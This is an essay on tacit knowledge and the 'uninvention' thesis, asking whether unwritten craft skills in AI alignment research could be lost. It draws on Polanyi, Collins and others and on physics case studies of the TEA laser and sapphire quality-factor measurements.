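# Tacit knowledge, the uninvention thesis, and what it implies for AI alignment research

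## What tacit knowledge is and what it means to uninvent a technology

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot, so it passes mainly from person to person through shared practice. Explicit knowledge, its counterpart, is knowledge that people have put into words, symbols or code. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists of science later used it to explain why one laboratory can perform an experiment and another cannot, even when both have the same published instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) concluded that if the people who can design nuclear weapons stop doing so and train no successors, the world will in a sense have uninvented those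 weapons, even if the diagrams remain in an archive.

That argument could apply to any field that depends on craft, not just bomb-making. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, may be one such field.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that somebody can formulate in words or symbols. People can therefore store it, copy it and send it to strangers in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has formulated completely, so documents and files alone cannot convey it. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people know how to do but could not explain. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no textbook on the subject, and they pointed out that adults teach a child to ride by showing the child what to do and giving encouragement through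 a series of mistakes, rather than by handing over a long list of instructions.

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had explained why telling is hard in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A person exercising a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on the many small acts that make it up without focusing on them. A cyclist who focused on each muscular movement would ride worse or fall off. Polanyi thought intellectual skills work the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside, and someone who classifies insects needs many years of practice to become expert. Polanyi granted that careful study can identify some elements of a skill, but the learner still has to discover how to combine them, which no teacher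 can do for them.

He also supplied the rule that a cyclist follows without knowing it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper on later work in this tradition, quotes his formula that to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve with four times the radius. No human rides by calculating this, though a robot with faster reactions might. So a correct description of a skill can be useless to someone who wants to learn it.

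The definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that nobody has written down yet and knowledge that nobody could write down. Philosophers and sociologists dispute how much belongs in the second group, or whether anything does. For someone worried about losing knowledge, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because a family recipe that the cook never wrote out disappears with the cook just as surely as a skill that no one could have put into words. However, someone could have saved the recipe by spending an afternoon writing it down.

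### Collins's two classifications

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists learn to repeat one another's experiments. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) identified at least five things that pass between two scientists when one who cannot get an experiment to work spends time in the laboratory of one who can. His examples come from physics, but most of the five have equivalents in cooking.

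- Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back as a trick of the trade, or what a journal has no room to print. A restaurant publishes the recipe for its sauce and leaves out the anchovy.
- Mismatched salience arises because any difficult procedure has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the two people worry about different ones. An aunt whose kitchen is always warm explains her bread without mentioning temperature. Her nephew, in a cold flat, asks about the flour.
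- Ostensive knowledge is what words, diagrams and photographs fail to convey and pointing or touching does. How stiff should the dough be? Put your hand in it.
- Unrecognised knowledge is something the expert does that matters, without realising that it matters. A baker never scrubs out the wooden trough, which carries yeast over from the last batch, and an apprentice picks up the same habit with neither of them noticing that anything has passed between them.
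- Uncognised knowledge is an ability people exercise with no idea how they do it. Collins's own example is speaking well-formed sentences in one's native language. He leaves open whether some of it is also uncognisable, beyond anyone's power ever to spell out.

Collins also described how a procedure that once needed all this contact becomes routine. Some of the tacit knowledge comes out when people talk and watch each other work, and scientists learn to state more of it as they understand the procedure better. Both are forms of codification, which means turning tacit knowledge into documents, code, procedures or training material. Engineers may also package the whole procedure as a "turnkey" device so that users no longer need the skill, which is usually called black-boxing. An easily overlooked route is that enough scientists visit enough laboratories for the skill to spread through the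 community while remaining tacit. A field that has relied on visits alone can look secure because it has plenty of competent people, yet have very little in its archive that a newcomer could use.

Nine years later, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) reclassified tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stands in the way of writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is what somebody could describe if they took the trouble, such as an unwritten family recipe. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. It includes the rules of a language and the understandings that let a cyclist get through traffic. Alone in an empty car park, a person could learn to balance but not what it means when a driver at a junction slows down and looks across.

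In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins conceded that his earlier writings had conflated the three kinds of tacit knowledge. He now classed both secrets and mismatched salience as relational, and saw "no deep reason" why such knowledge stays tacit. He thought people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but could not do the same for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present understanding leads there. He also stressed that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who always needs contact with someone who already has the knowledge.

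The science educator Keith Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objected that relational tacit knowledge does not belong in the category. If one person knows something and has not told another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is simply ignorant. Taber has a point about the word "tacit", but this knowledge is still unrecorded and is lost when the person who could have explained it is gone, so it matters to any argument about how knowledge is lost.

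### The uninvention thesis

The conventional view of nuclear weapons is that nobody can uninvent them, any more than people could undo the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted half of this. Explicit knowledge that people have copied widely and stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, and much of the explicit knowledge about bomb design has been public for decades. Their argument concerns the rest, and it runs in five steps:

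1. Designing and building the technology takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Practitioners hold that tacit knowledge, and newcomers acquire it by working with them.
3. Skill decays when people do not practise it.
4. If a field goes through a long enough hiatus, a period in which it stops practising and trains no successors, the tacit knowledge dies out.
5. Anyone who wants the technology after that cannot simply copy it from the surviving objects, diagrams and instructions, because these were never sufficient. They have to reinvent it.

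Loss in this sense need not be permanent. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the Palaeolithic skill of chipping flint into tools, which industrial societies had lost. But they had no instructions to follow, and nobody can be sure that they work the stone as their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that relearning a skill after it has died out is not necessarily any easier than learning it the first time.

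The philosopher J. C. Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, had already described a similar kind of loss in general terms. Some traditions, he argued, carry information that people could also put into words, though less conveniently. In others, the knowledge is inseparable from the way people hand it down, so it is lost when the tradition dissolves. He also noted that cycling, the favourite example of tacit knowledge, fits awkwardly, because he could not remember any apprenticeship in it. He saw other people riding, then fell off repeatedly until he sometimes managed to stay on.

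This matters for the fifth step. If everyone stopped cycling for a century, volunteers with a museum bicycle could probably relearn how to balance, because each failure does little harm and is obvious at once. Losing the teachers does lasting damage only where trial and error is slow or expensive, or where learners cannot easily tell success from failure. The effort needed for "reinvention" can therefore range from an afternoon's practice to a national programme.

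MacKenzie and Spinardi limited their claim. The hiatus they had in mind was long, "say, two generations", or roughly long enough that nobody who did the work would be left to teach it. Even then, they called nuclear weapons uninvented only in a qualified sense, and wrote that renewed development would have some, but not all, of the characteristics of reinvention. Unlike the first builders, later ones would know from the start that the weapons can be built, and that knowledge alone attracts money and focuses effort. They could also borrow skill from neighbouring fields, because people who run nuclear reactors understand how neutrons behave in fissile material, and military and civilian explosives specialists know how to shape a blast. Nor could MacKenzie and Spinardi rule out a cruder design that needs less skill. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down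 without stopping them.

They described their evidence, from designers' recollections and the history of weapons programmes, as strongly suggestive but not conclusive. More recent work on disarmament treats the loss of skill as one part of the process among several. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) writes that "unmaking" a weapons complex involves the erosion of tacit knowledge, the unravelling of materials and institutions, and a change in how people talk about the weapons.

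MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought accidental uninvention quite plausible, in which a state keeps its arsenal but stops testing and gradually loses much of the understanding behind it. This version is more likely to matter outside weapons policy, because people rarely abandon a field's knowledge on purpose.

### Alignment research and four questions to ask of it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots and AI agents, is a network of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. No engineer writes its behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell from the code whether it will be honest with a user or act the same way when no one is testing it. Researchers have to find out by experiment, then try to change the training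 so that the next model does better. They publish papers, code, sets of test questions and sometimes whole models, so much of the field's knowledge is explicit.

The rest might be tacit in three of alignment research's crafts: interpretability, red-teaming and experimental judgment. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain what it computes and why. A researcher might look for a pattern of activity that accompanies some concept, then alter the pattern and see whether the model's answers change. Red-teaming is probing a system for harmful or unintended behaviour before others encounter it, for instance by searching for wording that gets a model to do something it normally refuses. Experimental judgment is skill in choosing questions, designing tests and telling real results from artefacts, which are effects produced by the test itself. Researchers often call this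 skill research taste, which suggests that it is hard to write down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied weapons designers, so applying their thesis to alignment research is an inference. A hiatus in alignment research would also come about differently from one in weapons design, because it would not require a treaty. A company could disband a team, or researchers could hand the work to AI systems and stop training people to do it. Whether much would be lost depends on the craft, and four questions can help determine this.

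1. Has anybody recorded the skill? Notebooks, code, tutorials and accounts of failed attempts all count. A paper that reports a result is often a poor record of the skill that produced it, since it leaves out most of what the researchers tried and why they gave it up.

2. Can a competent outsider use the record without personal contact? An outsider here is someone with general training in machine learning who has never worked with the people concerned. Polanyi's bicycle formula gets a yes to the first question and a no to this one. Evidence on the point is easy to misread, because a successful replication may owe something to a phone call that nobody mentions in print.

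3. Do individuals hold the skill, or does a working group? If one person holds it, a single resignation can remove it and a single hire can bring it back. Some of it may instead lie in how colleagues divide the work, check each other and agree on what counts as convincing. Then breaking up the group could destroy the skill even though every member is alive and employed somewhere else.

4. Does it fade without practice, and how quickly? The third step of the thesis asserts that it does, but being tacit does not by itself make a skill perishable. Riding a bicycle is the standard example of tacit knowledge and also the proverbial example of something people never forget. A craft could be almost entirely unwritten and still come through a gap of several years, provided that its practitioners forget slowly and the AI systems they return to have not changed too much in the meantime.

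## Whether some knowledge cannot be written down

The uninvention thesis holds only if some of a field's knowledge is missing from its archive when the last practitioners leave. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about whether some of that knowledge is impossible to write down.

### The argument from rules

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) used the letter x in algebra to show that even mathematics depends on tacit knowledge. A pupil who can solve equations knows that x usually means the same thing in chalk, ballpoint or print, whatever the day of the week or the air temperature, but that a capital X or an italic x sometimes means something different. The x in x = 5y is the same as the x in 5y = x but not the x in x = 5z, unless y and z are equal, even though mathematicians use the letter in the same way in all three equations. Collins argued that a written list of all these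 rules would get more confusing as it grew, until it resembled a list of every past use of x, which would not tell a reader what to do with a new one.

The difficulty is general, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2n, which gives 10 next. It also fits 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which gives 34. A fifth example would rule out one of these formulas, but there is always another that fits all five. Adding an instruction for choosing between rules does not help, because the reader then has to apply that instruction correctly. Collins alludes to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll about the same problem in logic. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles to write down, as a further premise, the rule that leads to the conclusion. Then it asks for the rule for using that rule, and so on without end.

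People escape the regress through training. Collins wrote that it makes sense to say that Mr Jones taught me to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that he taught me to use symbols that week. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins traced this view to the philosopher Peter Winch and, through Winch, to Ludwig Wittgenstein. The view led Collins to think of scientists as learning a language rather than collecting pieces of information.

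The argument from rules is persuasive, but it applies to all knowledge, so it cannot identify which knowledge is at risk of being lost. Hundreds of millions of people know how to use the letter x in algebra, so if a field closed for fifty years, anyone who revived it would already be able to read equations. Uninvention depends on tacit knowledge specific to the field, and the argument does not show how much of that there is.

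### Turner's doubt that anything is shared

In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Stephen Turner (1994) questioned whether groups share tacit knowledge at all. Social theorists write about practices, traditions and paradigms as though group members share them and pass them on. Turner asked whether such things exist or whether "shared" and "inherited" are just figures of speech.

Turner's main objection was that he found no plausible mechanism by which a practice could pass from one person to another. A pupil only sees what the teacher does and hears what the teacher says, then forms habits from that and from being corrected. Another pupil, corrected on different occasions, forms different habits. Even if both learn to make the same good omelette, it does not follow that the same hidden thing inside each cook produced it. Turner therefore explained practices as individual habits.

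Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, later used this argument against Collins's collective tacit knowledge, the kind that people acquire by living in a society. He proposed a fully social account instead. People learn such things from one another, but he saw no need for a collective that holds the knowledge.

Collins (2016) again defended the idea, against another critic, in *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, which compares societies to tins of paint and people to objects dipped in them. He wrote that only humans know things, but that the knowledge is located in the society. For example, his grandchildren will learn English without intending to, whereas an adult who wants fluent French had better live in France. He expects a restaurant opened by a newly immigrant Italian family to keep its quality for a generation at most, because the new society's influence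 gradually replaces the old one's. In his earlier reply to reviewers, Collins likened the social to Newton's gravity, a mysterious action at a distance that nobody can see or touch but that has evident consequences. Gulick, arguing from Polanyi's side in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, objected that explaining practices by individual habits is too atomistic.

These replies do not really refute Turner. Neither side denies that immersion works, but individual habits, formed among people who constantly correct each other, would explain the restaurant's decline just as well. Newton's theory of gravity also included an equation that predicted the planets' orbits, and Collins has nothing comparable for the social.

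A cook's habits disappear with the cook on either account, so uninvention is possible whoever is right. But the dispute does affect what would count as recovery. If Turner is right, successors never receive their teachers' knowledge, even when a craft is thriving. They only acquire habits that work about as well. A revived craft that passed the same tests as the old one would then have lost nothing important, even if its new practitioners worked differently. The dispute also matters when a team breaks up. If the group held the knowledge, rehiring one member would recover only part of it. If only individuals held it, the team has lost the habit of correcting one another, which a new group could perhaps start again.

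### Knowledge that nobody has paid to write down

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray made a more practical objection in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). They argued that most of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so because the effort would outweigh the benefit. Writing takes an expert's time, and in a young field someone also has to develop a vocabulary. The benefit depends on how many people will use the document and for how long, so four people who share a workshop have little reason to write anything.

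They also warned that observers can mistake explicit knowledge for tacit knowledge. Suppose a group learned its trade from a manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. A visiting sociologist who never sees the manual might report that the group works from tacit knowledge, even though that knowledge is written down.

Collins accepts much of this, since his relational category covers such knowledge. But he told his reviewers that it is still tacit until somebody writes it down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new unwritten knowledge keeps appearing as a science advances and people tentatively try new things, so a field cannot finish writing everything down while it is still inventing.

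The uninvention thesis therefore survives the economists' objection, because it needs only that important knowledge is unwritten when people leave, not that nobody could have written it. But the thesis is much weaker if writing the knowledge down takes little time or money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group works out ten useful tricks a month and that each stays unwritten for six months on average. About sixty tricks are then unwritten at any moment, and those are lost if the whole group resigns at once. If the average delay falls to a week, only two or three tricks are at risk. The number never reaches zero while the group keeps inventing, but losing so few would be a nuisance and would not end the craft. Uninvention would then not be the usual result of stopping work, but would happen to fields that close in a hurry or whose managers decline to pay for a few months of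 writing and interviews.

The effort of writing is easy to underestimate, though, even when recording and transcription are cheap, because a useful document has to contain what its readers lack. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, argued that experts explaining a skill construct statements for a particular audience, relying on their ability to understand other people, rather than retrieving sentences they already had in their heads. An expert can rephrase an explanation when a colleague looks puzzled, but someone writing for readers forty years in the future cannot see their reactions and does not know what they will have studied.

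### Whether science will eventually explain it

Reductionists expect scientists to one day explain all human abilities through the physics and chemistry of the body and brain, leaving nothing that people can do but cannot, in principle, explain. In his 2001 paper on sapphire, Collins gave two reasons why this should not affect the study of laboratories. First, nobody fully understands abilities such as language, so for the foreseeable future even the knowledge that scientists can put into words will rest on abilities they cannot explain. Second, as long as science continues, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them and scientists can pass on some of the necessary skills only tacitly.

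Both replies concern timing, and the reductionists could still be right in the end. But a complete theory of the brain in 2300 would not help people trying to revive a lost craft in 2060. A correct explanation may also be useless for teaching, as Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle shows.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by building a machine that does the job. In his *Introduction* to the collection *Understanding the Tacit*, Turner wrote that people can program machines to do what bodily skill does, though in a different way. He took Collins's point to be that a machine can replace a person at a task without working by similar causes. A bread machine makes acceptable bread even if nobody has described what a baker's hands do. It would keep bread available after the last baker died, but it would not help anyone who wanted a kind of loaf it was not designed to make.

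### Whether language models hold tacit knowledge

Language models complicate the argument from rules. They learn largely by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, which is close to the list of past uses that Collins thought useless as a guide. Yet they use x correctly in equations nobody has written before. The text alone is not enough to produce this ability, which also depends on a training procedure and network design that favour some ways of continuing over others. But the right kind of learner can evidently learn a rule that nobody has stated from a record of past uses.

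Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies holds that someone tacitly knows a rule if the same inner state causes all the performances that fit the rule, whether or not the person can state it. A model that forms English plurals correctly would meet this definition if one internal mechanism produced "cats", "dogs" and the plural of a made-up word, but not if it had stored each plural separately. Researchers can in principle check which is the case by examining the model's workings.

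Collins uses "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people acquire from one another, and he thinks models lack most of it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argued that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation, through which a child absorbs what the people around it take for granted. Developers instead try to correct a model's behaviour after it has learned.

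Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire some of their knowledge through conversation rather than from written sources. Their main example is an unorthodox paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins sent it to a small group of physicists in the field. One called it professionally done and praised its clear figures, but they all decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, they noticed that both the journal and the paper cited a small circle of people, and the paper struck them as a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements almost entirely by talking in small, closed groups of experts, and language models do not take part in those conversations.

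Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone, since fringe journals probably leave statistical traces. They object that a model relying on these traces would reject all radical new ideas along with the bad ones. But the physicists' own criteria carry some of the same risk, and one of them volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

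Collins and Thorne also tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in the last week of April 2025. In the original game, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers the chance to switch, which raises the probability of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne changed only the players, who became survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. They also collected 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they lacked an explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat. Someone who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

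Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the new puzzle once people had discussed it in print, and they explain an earlier improvement in the same way. In 2023, the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT gave the standard advice even when the doors were made of glass, and a year or so later it no longer made that mistake. But one of their examples fits this explanation badly. Collins tried a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how.

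Ten human replies and a set of models from early 2025 are weak evidence for a general limit, but Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. This is no longer true in mathematics. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and the model had no written discussion of the solution to copy.

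Collins and Thorne allow for machine discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where experts agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics might qualify, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. But they also write that any domain in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If a computer's success is the evidence that a domain is hypernormal, no success could count against their view.

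MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention thesis assumed that practitioners hold the know-how that nobody has put into words. A model could store it too, in a file that people can copy and keep for decades. Training on text can transfer only as much of a craft as the text reveals, but developers also train models through practice, by rewarding attempts that pass a test. A model might acquire skills this way that no document contains. As with Nyíri's cycling, this works best where success is easy to check. It would be harder to use for teaching a model to judge which unorthodox papers deserve attention, and probably for many judgements in alignment research.

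### Complete proofs and missing understanding

A mathematical proof is about as close as people get to fully explicit knowledge, since it is supposed to contain everything a trained reader needs to check the result. Yet someone can now publish a proof without understanding it. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, described this problem in *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee wrote that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors needing to understand the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. It expects such authors to struggle to explain their result or suggest what researchers should try next.

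For its 2027 meeting, the committee therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the paper must still contain every claim and proof that reviewers need, and the video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

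The committee also limited each author to five papers, mainly to control volume, and called its new rules experiments. It had received about 800 submissions for each of the two previous meetings and thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list from STOC contains 1,665 submissions, but that count doesn't measure how many authors failed to understand their work.

Some of what these authors lack can be written down. A good introduction can explain why a problem matters and what others have tried, but an AI system can also write that introduction, so reviewers cannot use it to judge what the author understands.

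Other people can still come to understand the proof by studying it. According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture closely, using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and working with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Aaronson thinks she now probably understands the proof as well as anyone, and she has explained it in two whiteboard talks. But she and her colleagues were already specialists in a field that was still active. After a long hiatus, the archived proof would still be correct, but its readers would have to make sense of it without such specialists to teach them.

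## Observations of laboratories trying to copy one another

Experimenters who try to repeat published work usually have much less to go on than the reader of an archived proof, who has the whole proof even if they cannot understand it. Collins followed two groups of physicists trying to reproduce what another laboratory had achieved. One was building a laser in the early 1970s, and the other was making a measurement on sapphire in the late 1990s.

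### The TEA laser

Gas lasers can produce more power at higher pressure, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had announced one that worked above about half an atmosphere. Origin's laser sent current across the tube rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called it the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

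In the summer of 1971, Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built or was building a TEA laser. He asked each one to name others, a method called snowball sampling, and found seven. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

A snowball sample reaches people through their contacts, so it could miss a laboratory that had built the laser alone from published papers. That case would count most against Collins. He checked for such laboratories by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire found three of his seven laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one. None of the checks found a new laboratory. But if they were independent, and were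 as likely to find an isolated laboratory as a connected one, all three would still miss an isolated laboratory about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21).

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff or students with one that already had a working laser. He counted twelve links along which the skill had passed, four of which involved people moving for a long period. Twice, Collins heard about failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

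In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was then so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, kept the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

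One written sentence about the length of the lead would have solved this problem, but someone first had to realise that the length mattered. Even experts often missed such details. A physicist at Origin told Collins that he understood why another laboratory's laser worked only because of his previous experience. The laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another physicist had four mutually contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked.

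Experts could also ask for more precision than was needed. One design needed electrodes with a particular curve, which the source laboratory described with a set of equations, suggesting that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

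Rivalry often kept the laboratories from talking to one another. Several university groups feared that larger organisations would take their ideas and get ahead of them. Nobody reported that a laboratory had refused visitors outright, but some hosts showed only part of the equipment, or answered questions without volunteering anything, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about everything important. One scientist said he always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". When Collins later gave one laboratory's useful results to another, the recipient still did not contact the first laboratory. A member of Origin said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

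It is therefore hard to tell how much of the trouble came from knowledge that people could not write down and how much from knowledge they chose not to share. Collins's accounts differ on how good the articles were. In 2021 he remembered the journals having very good information, but in 1974 he wrote that the first article lacked essential detail and that some physicists thought the early ones would mislead anyone who tried to build from them. The 1974 account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it while still interviewing the people involved. People in a field that is closing down have fewer rivals to fear, so they might agree to write down what they had withheld.

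Better articles came later. One gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

Physicists could also invent much of the device independently. The British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version, although they had apparently not thought of the simpler one. This weakens any inference from the failed attempts to copy the laser from articles. A group that can telephone someone with a working laser has little reason to spend another year working alone, so we cannot infer from these failures how long a group with nobody to call would have needed. Collins also warned that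 he had chosen an unusually suitable case, a new field in which scientists had learned little of the necessary skill during their training.

Teaching also took time from the experts' own work. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and he said the demands for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a full year.

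### The quality factor of sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly it stops ringing after someone strikes it. It equals πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its initial amplitude. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the crystals in Collins's second study, a Q of 4×10⁸ gives a τ of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 5×10⁷ gives less than 7 minutes. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, but this hardly fits his remark that physicists could measure the decay in about 20 minutes.) Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they would add less noise to the signal.

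For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but Collins writes that nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5×10⁷ until the summer of 1999. Some Western physicists doubted the results or wondered whether the Russians had special crystals. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War had also kept the two communities apart.

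To measure Q, a physicist hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, switches the field off, and uses a laser to track how the vibration decays. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp holding the thread, and any remaining air, so poor technique lowers the measured Q, which is much harder to raise by accident.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were right because they had seen how carefully Checkhov and his colleagues worked. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 combinations of suspension with it, but could not get a Q above about 2×10⁷. When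 they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

Those three weeks are poor evidence about skill, because an expert might also have failed with that crystal. But the group still trusted Checkhov, and he returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. They spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such result in the West. American-grown sapphire gave a similar value, so the Russians' success did not depend on special crystals. A Glasgow physicist who had been present during Checkhov's visits later repeated the measurement at Stanford without Russian help.

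Collins sorted what the group had learned using his five categories of tacit knowledge.

| Part of the procedure | What the Glasgow group did or knew before | What Checkhov showed them | Collins's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before each run | Pump for half as long, and keep the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed knowledge or mismatched salience |
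| Length of suspension | Used lengths similar to those planned for full-size detectors | Keep it as short as possible, so that the thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal | Concealed knowledge or mismatched salience |
| Clamp | Could learn from written descriptions that clamping mattered | Make tiny adjustments again and again | Mainly ostensive knowledge |
| Thread | Used steel piano wire | Use very fine Chinese silk | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge |
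| Grease | Used a commercial laboratory grease | Use a little animal fat or grease from human skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge |

The grease on the thread was the hardest detail to specify. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on each thread. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. An experienced member of the group judged the amount from the band of grease left on the crystal.

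Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, available in English since 1985, recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal and suggested pork fat. It also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that readers could easily take the diagram as schematic. So people reviving the measurement from an archive would find some of the right instructions but not know which to take literally.

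Collins thought that no uncognised knowledge, the kind people use without knowing how, had passed between the two groups, because they already shared a broad language of science. Successors two generations later might not share it. Laboratories could also succeed without visits. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

### Recording how hard an experiment was

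The leader of the Glasgow group said that they had learned patience most of all. They used to be tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. Collins treats this as knowledge of how difficult the task is. For example, someone who thought people could learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off for a few minutes and decide that nobody can ride one.

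He therefore proposed that experimenters publish a "second order measure of skill", an idea he had developed with the sociologist Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. The measure would record how long the first success took and how much work the experiment still takes. In his illustrative example, a group first succeeds after 17 months and about 165 runs of about a day each. Later measurements on new samples need about 7 runs (roughly 1 to 13) of about two hours each. Assuming eight-hour days, the first success takes about 1,320 hours of runs and a later one takes about 14.

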